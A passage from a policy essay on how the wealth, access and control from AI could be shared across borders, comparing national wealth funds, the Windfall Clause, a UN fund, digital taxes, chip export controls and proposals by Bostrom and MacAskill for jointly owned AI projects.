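| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, June | $266 | $11 | $13 | $0.55 |
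| 50% of both, June | $2,660 | $111 | $133 | $5.50 |
| 5% of both, December | $421 | $18 | $21 | $0.88 |
| 50% of both, December | $4,210 | $176 | $211 | $8.80 |
| Sanders's estimated $7 trillion fund | $20,500 | $854 | $1,020 | $43 |

A 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would not make anyone rich. For it to pay every American $1,000 a year, the two companies would have to be worth about $137 trillion together, more than the world produces in a year.

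In his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders promises everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That figure is right if the fund is worth $7 trillion, but a half stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would supply only about a fifth of that. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centre owners and other companies. Investors might also value all these companies less once a commission with goals other than profit held half the votes.

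Finding the cash would be harder still, because the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come mostly from dividends, but OpenAI is still burning a lot of cash, and few fast-growing companies pay out close to 5% of their value each year. Early payments would therefore probably be much smaller than $1,000 unless Congress borrowed to make up the difference.

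The value of the shares would also fluctuate. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 eight days later. A 5% stake in Anthropic alone would have risen from about $144 per American to about $238. Futurism, a technology news site, objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the industry's booms and busts, when the government could instead expand programmes such as unemployment insurance.

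That is a good objection if the fund replaces unemployment insurance. But as an addition to it, AI shares have the advantage that they should do best if AI takes over a lot of work, which is when people would most need the money. This argument applies at least as well to a call-centre worker in Manila, who faces the same risk as one in Ohio but would get no share under any of the plans.

### Norway and Alaska

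Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models. According to The Fulcrum, Norway's fund holds $2.1 trillion, built from oil revenue and invested in shares and other assets, and now contributes more to the public budget than oil profits do. Norwegians benefit through public services rather than cheques, so a Polish nurse living in Oslo benefits too, while a Norwegian who has spent her adult life in Spain gets much less.

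Alaska does send cheques, and every Alaskan, including children, received $1,312 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The payment has varied widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. A newcomer from Ohio qualifies after living in Alaska for a full calendar year, and someone who moves away for good loses the payment. Alaska originally planned to pay people more for each year they had lived there, but the US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982. So neither fund pays people according to what they contributed or simply for being citizens.

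Norway's and Alaska's oil funds are large per resident because both places have a lot of oil and few people. Norway's fund comes to about $375,000 per resident, and Alaska's $89 billion fund comes to about $120,000. Even Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund would come to only $20,500 per American.

Oil lies under a particular place, and the law in both Norway and Alaska made much of it public property before anyone pumped it, which is why the people who live there get the money. An AI company, by contrast, makes its product using knowledge from all over the world, and the public did not own that product to begin with. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies differ too much from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds for the comparison to work.

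Oil exists whether or not it is taxed, but a tax can stop people from building a company. A founder who knows she will lose half her company once it reaches $200 million in revenue may start it in another country, or not at all.

Sanders avoids some of these problems by calling AI a public resource. But the resource he describes is everyone's books, songs, code and research, which belong to people in Kenya as much as to people in Ohio. If he relied on location instead, he could point to American land, power stations and courts, but these would justify an ordinary tax rather than a claim to half the shares. The more AI resembles oil, the stronger the case for a purely national fund. But anyone who agrees with Paine that the earth was originally common property would say that even Norway owes the rest of the world something for its oil.

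Alaska also unintentionally shares a little of its oil money with the rest of the country, because Alaskans owe federal income tax on their dividends. An American AI dividend would not be shared with other countries in this way, because there is no world income tax.

### How the funds look from each position

The state-based view is the most favourable to national funds, at least in Blake's version, which supports a dividend for everyone who must obey the country's laws. Such a dividend fits Sanders's "every man, woman and child in the United States" better than OpenAI's "every citizen".

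If national ties matter in themselves, then on Hurka's account a fund that Americans voted for and helped to run is preferable to shares that OpenAI donated, and on Davis's account the health care and schooling in Sanders's bill are preferable to cheques.

Nozick's followers would reject Sanders's tax as a seizure of property. They could accept a donation, as long as the government didn't pressure companies into making it. That may be hard to ensure when the same government decides whether a company can release its next model.

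Goodin could accept an American fund for American workers as long as other states could protect their people too. If AI left the Philippines unable to insure its own workers, he would expect the United States to help before it paid a dividend.

Someone who believes in a global minimum could accept most of Sanders's fund. At his valuation, it would pay out about $350 billion a year. Shared equally among the poorest tenth of humanity, that would be about $427 each, or more than a dollar a day. Supporters of a minimum would not demand the whole payout, but they would want the fund to cover the American share of the minimum's cost before distributing the rest.

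Tan would say the same about whatever global justice requires, and if it requires global equality, that could be most of the money. The fund would make incomes in the United States more equal without bringing the farmer's income any closer to them. It might widen the gap slightly, because some of the shareholders who would lose half their stake are foreign, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, which has invested about $65 billion in OpenAI.

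### Is a national fund a first step?

Defenders of a national fund can reply that it could be a first step toward wider sharing. At present a few shareholders own most of the AI companies, and a poor country can only ask them for gifts. Once the public owned a large stake, Congress could send part of the income abroad through an ordinary spending law. If it sent a tenth of that income, the yearly payment to each American would fall from about $1,020 to about $920.

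The idea has already spread to Malaysia. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that he agreed with it in principle and had asked two ministries to study a fund for Malaysians, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. Malaysia has no company like OpenAI to tax, but it has some bargaining power over companies that want to build there. Google, for instance, has agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply as part of a $15 billion investment. That water spending comes to about 17 ringgit, or a few dollars, per Malaysian. A poorer country where no company wants to build data centres would get less.

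A national fund could also make wider sharing harder. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of a model. It would have a similar interest in other countries' taxes. If the Philippines taxed American AI services to retrain its call-centre workers, the fund would lose money, as would every American who received payments from it. This would give American officials another reason to oppose such taxes.

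Whether this first step leads to sharing with people abroad therefore depends on the terms of the fund. If the law reserved a fixed share of the income for them from the beginning, Americans would never come to count on the whole, whereas adding that share later would mean taking away money Americans already thought of as theirs.

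## How could the money be shared across borders?

An American wealth fund would send money abroad only if Congress chose to. Other schemes rely on promises by companies, contributions to the United Nations, or taxes that poorer countries collect themselves. One way to compare them is by what the farmer could do if the money stopped. She could only ask a charity to resume its payments, but she could sue a tenant who stopped paying rent.

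### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract promising to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The contract would measure pre-tax profits as a share of world output, so the thresholds would rise as the world got richer. The paper's schedule, offered only as an illustration, works like income tax brackets.

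| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of it. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the last $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion. The total is about $251 billion, just over a tenth of its profit. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion.

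O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would get the money, and the amount per person depends heavily on that choice. If the 193 members of the United Nations received equal amounts, each would get $1.3 billion. That is less than a dollar for each person in India and about $130,000 for each person in Tuvalu. If everyone in the world received the same, each person would get about $31. If the money went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $360, or almost a dollar a day.

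Companies might sign to win goodwill, attract staff and make governments less likely to seize their assets. Signing early would also be cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million today. They argue that American courts should judge the promise by this expected cost, so directors could sign without breaching their duty to shareholders.

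The expected cost of promising to share a windfall rises as the windfall gets closer. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same amount every year starting ten years from now, the expected cost would be about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this problem and called the project time-sensitive. No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause.

A company that did sign might try to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they are. If it sold its AI business to a company that hadn't signed, the clause would apply to the money from the sale. But Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* points out that companies can reinvest their profits or keep delaying when they reach the profit threshold. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as taking in tens of billions of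 dollars while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money. A company could dominate the world economy for years before reporting a large profit.

A company that owed hundreds of billions would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and could fight the contract in court or put pressure on lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the legal fees of whoever distributes the money and give them access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They cite OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a precedent. The cap limited OpenAI's first investors to 100 times what they had put in, but OpenAI abandoned it when it restructured in 2025. Having an outside party to the contract would at least make the promise harder to drop.

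Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed, putting the more generous companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the windfall in shares and giving new investors a stronger claim on profits than the recipients have. They also say the clause would hardly reduce the incentive to innovate, because it applies only at profits that companies are very unlikely to reach. This argument is weaker for today's leading companies than it was in 2020.

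The clause starts as charity because signing is voluntary. Once a company signs, it owes the money as a debt, but to the organisation that distributes it rather than to the farmer. O'Keefe and colleagues mention giving individuals the right to challenge the fund's management in court. That would let the farmer sue over how the fund spent its money, but she still couldn't make another company join.

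### What has happened since

The closest thing to a windfall promise came in October 2026, when Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At Anthropic's early December value of $1.63 trillion, 5% would be worth about $82 billion. If the fund gave away a twentieth of that each year, it would distribute about $4 billion annually, or 50 cents for each person in the world.

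Because the gift consists of shares, it can grow in value even if the company reports no profit. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, its board decides whether to add more shares, and the company has not promised to spend any of the money abroad. It has mentioned donations to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations", and its main example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. For now, the farmer might receive money from this fund but has no right to it.

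The Windfall Trust's original plan, described in Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, was for a fund belonging to all of humanity. Everyone born on Earth would have had a share, and the poorest would have received payments first. In late 2024, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, was turning the project into a separate organisation.

Since then the trust has mostly done research and given advice, and the global fund does not exist yet. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for responding to AI's economic effects and offers help with plans for individual countries. In July 2026 the trust and Partnership on AI brought 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations to a workshop in Washington, according to the partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future*. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a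 profile of the trust's chief executive, calls the trust a "policy accelerator".

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, still argues for a global dividend. Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, she appeals to the shared knowledge behind AI. She also suggests a bargain in which AI companies get the copyright exemptions they want and the public gets an income.

One of her models is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments and holds children's shares in trust until adulthood, while Alaska can cut its dividend in a bad year. The farmer would need legal protection like the tribe's, but no world legislature exists to provide it.

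A dividend would avoid a common objection to foreign aid, that corrupt governments steal it. A fund could pay people through their phones, so people living under a dictator would not lose their share because of his actions. Phone payments can still be stolen. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people this way, lost about $900,000 to fraud in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2022.

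Cash also can't replace public services. In the earlier example of a country whose tax revenue collapsed, the government was $4 billion short, or $100 for each of its 40 million people. Sending everyone $100 would not reopen the hospitals, so some of the money would have to go through the government. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that two people approve every payment, that whistleblowers receive rewards, and that outsiders review the spending. These rules would be better at controlling the fund than at controlling the ministry that receives its money.

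### The United Nations fund

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for a much smaller sum at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, which he called "less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". It would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, and for the local conditions that help people use them.

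That is true of the largest technology companies, which take in more than $300 billion a year. The same sum would be 6% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion, which is closer to the scale of the specialist AI companies. Private investors put about 95 times that sum into American AI in 2025.

The $3 billion fund comes to less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world, which would not build much. But at the target price of $0.34 per student per year in the proposed standard for educational AI, it would cover 500 million students for more than 17 years. No top model is that cheap yet, but the comparison suggests that the fund should help people use AI rather than build data centres.

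No government or company appears to have announced a contribution since February. In July, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), the Secretary-General told a conference in Shanghai that AI could widen global inequality unless countries cooperate, and urged governments and companies to work together.

This is charity, and donors can change their minds. In 2025 the United States cancelled more than 80% of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, within a few weeks. Powerful countries could also use shared benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their own interests, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. A country whose clinics depended on the fund might feel unable to vote against its largest donor at the UN.

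Even formal sharing agreements have often disappointed the weaker side. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the example of poorer countries that supply genetic material for medical research but usually don't get the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics.

Francesco Fuso Nerini, a researcher in Stockholm and Oxford, suggests that AI companies could contribute through existing international funds for development and climate, which would avoid having to set up a new fund. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute reports that he also proposes using AI wealth to reward people anywhere for useful work, such as restoring ecosystems or distributing food, after AI and other people have checked it. The farmer might earn money by planting trees, which is more dignified than receiving a gift, but this approach leaves out people who are too old or ill to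 work.

### Taxes that poorer countries could collect

A tax doesn't need a donor's goodwill. The difficulty for a country without AI companies is finding something to tax.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where people use it. AI systems handle text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. With a 10% token tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the customer's government 10 cents. The cloud company running the model would check and report the token count, making it harder for the AI company to understate its sales. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence, so they want rates to differ by language to avoid penalising speakers of those languages.

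Taxing foreign digital services where people buy them is already practical. The Philippines has charged its 12% value-added tax on them since June 2025. But a token tax would miss a clinic that runs a downloadable model on its own computer, because the clinic buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues also exempt AI that businesses buy for their own operations, to avoid discouraging investment. In the Manila example, that would include the phone company's $3 million AI system. Without the exemption, the tax on that system would still go to the United States, because the phone company is American, rather than to the Philippines, which lost the jobs.

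A country could levy a withholding tax on payments its businesses make to foreign AI companies. Under a 10% tax, a bank in Nairobi that owed an American AI company $100 would send $10 of it to the Kenyan government. Kenya could collect the tax even if the company booked its profits in Ireland, because the payment starts in Kenya. Many tax treaties restrict such taxes, but the UN's model treaty, which countries can copy in their negotiations, has allowed them on automated digital services since 2021.

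Governments could also add up a company's worldwide profits and use a formula to divide them among countries. American states already do this with companies that operate in several states. The states once commonly gave equal weight to sales, staff and property, but most now rely mainly on sales, partly because counting staff and property gives companies a reason to put them elsewhere.

To see how much these taxes might raise, take the same country of 40 million people with its $4 billion gap. Suppose AI companies sell $1 trillion of services a year worldwide and make $300 billion in profit. The country accounts for 0.1% of those sales, half to households and half to businesses, and the companies have no staff or data centres there.

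| Tax | What it applies to | Yearly revenue for the country |
|---|---|---|
| 10% token tax | household use | $50 million |
| 10% withholding tax | payments by businesses | $50 million |
| 25% profit tax, divided by sales | 0.1% of world AI profits | $75 million |
| 25% profit tax, divided equally by sales, staff and property | 0.03% of world AI profits | $25 million |
| 25% profit tax, divided by population | 0.49% of world AI profits | $366 million |

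None of these comes close to $4 billion. A country's revenue from sales-based taxes depends on how much AI it buys, and poor countries buy little even if they have lost many jobs to AI. The country's own households might also pay part of the token tax through higher prices, in which case some of the $50 million would only move from them to their government.

Dividing profits by population raises several times as much as the other methods, and it comes closest to treating everyone's claim as equal. It is also the hardest to justify to people who think a country must contribute to a company's profits before it can tax them. A formula based on sales fits their view better, since a company that sells in a country relies on that country's courts and roads.

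A government receives tax revenue by right, but a farmer in that country benefits only if the government spends the money well. If it doesn't, the right to vote would help her more than a better tax treaty.

### Why countries undercut each other

Taxing profits is hard for any country to do alone. If two countries each tax profits at 25%, and a company reports $50 billion of profit in each, each government collects $12.5 billion. If one cuts its rate to 15%, the company moves all its profits there on paper, and that government collects $15 billion while the other gets nothing. The other then matches the 15% rate, the profits split evenly again, and each collects $7.5 billion. Either could then collect more by cutting its rate to 10%.

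Taxes on sales to local customers are less affected by this, because a company that moves its profits to Ireland still has its customers in Kenya. Countries need an agreement to protect taxes on profits. In 2021 more than 130 of them backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, under which other countries would collect the difference if a company paid less. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from the rules that let other countries collect that difference.

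Even a minimum tax that every country applied would mostly help the countries where companies report profits or have their headquarters. Similarly, the French economist Gabriel Zucman told the G20 in 2024 that a yearly 2% tax on billionaires' wealth would raise $200 billion to $250 billion, but most of it would go to the countries where billionaires live. Coordination stops governments from undercutting one another, but they would need a further agreement to share the revenue.

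Powerful countries can also block taxes they dislike, an objection Irwin and colleagues consider. Canada had a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users. It withdrew the tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The Philippines would probably find such a tax even harder to keep.

Rich countries would have more to share if they taxed their own AI companies effectively. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how productive AI would have to be to pay for a benefit worth 11% of American national output. The model assumes that AI creates no new jobs, so it is a stress test rather than a forecast. If the government captures 15% of the income from AI, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks it can do. If the government captures a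 third, 3.2 times is enough.

In Nayebi's formula, the required productivity rises with the benefit to the power of 0.66. Adding another 1% of output for people abroad, about $300 billion a year, would therefore raise the required productivity by only about 6%. Whether the government can collect the tax matters far more.

### Owning a share before the money arrives

In their 2025 essay *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that all these schemes may come too late. By the time AI companies are rich enough to owe a windfall, they may also be powerful enough to avoid paying it, and people without jobs may have little power to make them pay. Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, want to spread skills, tools and ownership beforehand, which they call "predistribution". Their best example is the American GI Bill of 1944,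 which gave veterans education and loans for homes and businesses instead of only an income.

They worry most about poorer countries, which could become permanently dependent on richer ones. They suggest that international funds pay for electricity, internet access and computing power there, and that AI companies charge lower prices in poorer places. These measures would help the farmer run a business with AI, but would not give her a share in the companies that supply it. The essay's ownership plans, such as a national wealth fund, a British AI bond and city investment pools, would mostly benefit a country's own citizens. A call-centre worker in Manila who gets cheap AI tools may still lose her job to the same tools.

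An international fund could buy shares for people like her, and the price would depend greatly on how early it bought. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so 1% of it cost $615 million. Even if later share issues had reduced that stake by a third, it would have been worth about $11 billion in early December 2026, more than three times the target for the UN fund. But this is clear only in hindsight, and a fund that had put the same amount into a company that failed would have lost money that could have paid for clinics.

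Poor people might also have to sell their shares too soon. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova describes how most people, who needed cash and knew little about markets, sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became very rich. Czechoslovakia, which had a more stable economy and explained its voucher scheme to the public, did better. A global fund could hold the shares on people's behalf and forbid them to sell, but the farmer would then have something closer to a dividend than to property she could borrow against to buy a tractor.

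She would still have a stronger claim than under any of the other schemes. A company that pays dividends can't leave out one ordinary shareholder because she is foreign or because of how her government voted at the UN. Someone has to give her the shares or buy them for her, but only once, whereas a donor would have to keep giving every year.

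## How could access and control be shared?

Dennis and colleagues list two things besides money that an AI-rich country could share: access to finished AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips, data and trained engineers. The farmer's country might receive a yearly payment, a cheap medical system for its clinics, or a data centre and people who can run it. The payment would be the most flexible, since her government could spend it on other needs, such as roads. The data centre would give her government the most control, because the government could use it to train systems on local languages and crop diseases.

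Access to AI depends on internet connections and engineers, which many poor places lack. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of people in sub-Saharan African cities had internet access, compared with 12% in rural areas. A medical AI system that works only online would reach cities long before it reached rural areas. Poor countries can also lose the engineers they train. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there.

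### Why countries share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing AI. Some people want to support economic development. Others want to support technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own people. Governments that lead in AI may also want geopolitical advantage, such as allies, customers and support for their rules.

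These motives can conflict over a single gift. Suppose the United States offers the farmer's country a free medical AI that runs on servers in Virginia. A doctor who wants to save lives would accept. A minister who wants the country to be self-reliant would worry that clinics would come to depend on it, and an American diplomat might like the offer because it creates that dependence. If the gift were a data centre instead, the minister would be pleased, the doctor might prefer nurses and electricity, and American defence officials would want to know who was using the chips.

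National self-interest and global justice sometimes both favor sharing. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in space would endanger everyone's satellites. There could be a similar case for sharing AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, since a cyberattack on one country often spreads to others.

Access could also be a reward for following safety rules, on the model of "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. But such a reward works only if the giver can take it away, and the minister worries about that power. Dennis and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. This made the world safer, but those countries have increasingly resented the lasting inequality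 between themselves and the nuclear powers.

### Restrictions on chips

The United States has limited exports of advanced chips since 2022, mainly to keep them from China. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed the limits for one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. Approved Chinese customers could buy it under an arrangement that pays the United States 25%, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, also requires buyers to screen their own customers.

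The 25% payment fits badly with a security reason for the controls, because paying it doesn't stop a chip from helping an army. BIS argues that controlled sales strengthen the American technology industry, which may be true but is a reason of national advantage. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then ease the restriction in return for concessions.

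Chinese companies also got round the controls by renting chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. A new rule took effect on 19 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence for American chips if they will give companies from China, Russia or 20 other countries more computing power than about 750 H200s provide.

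The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. It exempts American companies that report what they do. A Brazilian university therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company can send to its own data centre in São Paulo without one. The exemption has a security reason, since American companies are easier for the American government to police, but it also makes Americans more likely to run Brazil's AI.

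### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the American government extended its controls from chips to models when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter covered every country and every foreign national, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

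Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. It replied that the method had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order barred far more people than its stated reason justified. Fear of Russian spies is a good reason to bar them, and perhaps anyone likely to help them, but a poor reason to bar a Kenyan nurse. The order also covered allies, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards. The government could reply that spies would evade a narrower ban by lying about where they live, but they could also evade this one by lying about being American.

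The legal basis was also doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one of the two provisions Lutnick used concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and that nobody had used such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The department had also long held that using software remotely is not an export.

Two weeks later Lutnick let a group of "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had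 meanwhile limited its new model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The order was a short, accidental test of national partiality in access, because everyone lost the models and American organisations got one back first. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so few users can have suffered much. The harm would have been greater if hospitals had already depended on the newest models.

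### A company that anyone could buy into

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to make it harder for one government to control AI in this way. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. If the United States were the host country, it could still regulate the companies and stop them from releasing dangerous products.

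Foreign governments would probably want some control as well as profit, and the American government would hesitate to give control to its rivals. To address this, Bostrom proposes several classes of share that would earn the same profit but carry different numbers of votes. A Class A share would carry 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Class C shares might go to founders and other key parties.

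Profit and control could then go to very different groups. Suppose the company issued 8 billion Class A shares, 1.9 billion Class B shares and 0.1 billion Class C shares.

| Class | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 8 billion | 6% |
| B | 19% | 19 billion | 15% |
| C | 1% | 100 billion | 79% |

Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. But in his example, the holders of 1% of the shares could outvote everyone else.

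He also suggests limiting how much any one country and its citizens could buy, perhaps to 20%. At Anthropic's early December value of $1.63 trillion, a 20% stake would cost $326 billion, which Norway could pay from its oil fund. The country of 40 million people described earlier would need $16.3 billion for just 1%, slightly more than its government spent in a year on clinics, schools and police before it lost its tax revenue.

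Investors would also need some assurance that the host government would not seize the company once it became immensely valuable. Bostrom proposes that the government publicly pledge not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, and that laws and treaties back up the pledge if possible. The company could put data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its word. It could also give those countries a joint off switch. If nine countries held keys, for example, the data centres might run only while at least four of them kept sending a coded signal, so it would take six to stop the machines by staying silent.

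The shareholders might be the strongest protection against the United States seizing the company, since powerful people in many countries would lose money. But protecting investors from the American government also protects them from redistribution. A firm promise against confiscatory taxes would rule out Sanders's 50% tax, and possibly a windfall tax to pay for a global minimum. Bostrom expects ordinary taxes to spread some of the gains, though he accepts that by default most of the company's tax would go to its host country.

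### What the inequality figures leave out

Bostrom argues that his plan would be fairer than a project owned by the American government, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient. This measure of inequality is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything.

To calculate the Gini coefficient of ownership, you line up everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest and plot the share of the total owned by everyone up to each point in the line. If Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, owned a project in equal parts and no one else owned any, the plot would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 100%. The area under the plot would be a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so it would equal 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice this area, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient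 for stock ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, because the coefficient for all wealth is about 0.89 and stocks are more concentrated than other wealth.

The arithmetic is right, but very different distributions of shares can have the same Gini coefficient. It is 0.91 if 91% of people own no shares and the other 9% own equal amounts. It is also 0.91 if the richest 1% own 92% of the shares and everyone else splits the remaining 8% equally. The farmer owns nothing in the first case and about 8% of the average holding in the second. Most people in the world probably own no shares, so Bostrom's plan would leave the farmer with nothing, roughly as the American project would.

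The lower figure also doesn't show who would lose. If Americans shared a national project equally, as Bostrom assumes, an American cleaner without savings would have the same stake in it as a billionaire. Under open investment she would have none, while investors in London and Riyadh would gain. A global egalitarian who cares most about the worst-off should not count that exchange in favor of open investment.

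We also can't infer much about influence from the comparison of share ownership. With the share classes above, votes would be far more concentrated than profits. Control can be concentrated even in companies with one vote per share. Bostrom notes that three American asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

His best reply is that people in poor countries would have even less influence over the realistic alternatives, such as a secret American project or a closely held private company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf. That would give the farmer something, but somebody would have to pay for the shares, as with the international fund that might have bought Anthropic shares in 2025.

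### A project run by several governments

Another model is Intelsat, a Washington-based organisation of governments that built a worldwide satellite communications network. Members invested in it, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the network. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries gained power over time.

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as work in progress. Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to making chips. Members would ban the largest AI training runs outside the project. The project would hire companies to build the systems.

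Founders would pay for their shares, while non-members in "good standing" would get theirs free. For illustration, the table assumes that the project pays out $1 trillion a year and that 150 countries, with 6 billion people in total, are in good standing.

| Owner | Share of the project | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $1,520 |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | about $360 |
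| Countries in good standing | 10% | $17 on average |
| Other members and investors | 23% | depends on who buys |

Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. A country of 40 million people would receive about $667 million a year, around a sixth of the $4 billion gap in the earlier example. Countries would have a treaty right to the money, which is better than charity, but each founder's share reflects bargaining power. Tan would ask what justice requires before setting aside 52% for Americans.

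With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a system and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy shares but not vote, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members. If companies bought 12% of the project and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. It could then make major decisions alone unless five other founders also had to agree. The main proposal requires the founders' agreement, but the draft treaty does not.

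MacAskill adds physical checks that would protect the other founders if the United States tried to take over the project. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, all the founders would have kill switches, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

The farmer's country would be an outsider. To stay in good standing, it would have to refrain from attacking members and from large training runs, which it couldn't afford anyway. In return it would get cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it lost that standing, it would lose all AI-related trade. If AI ran much of the world economy, that would be close to a full embargo, and the members would decide which countries faced it.

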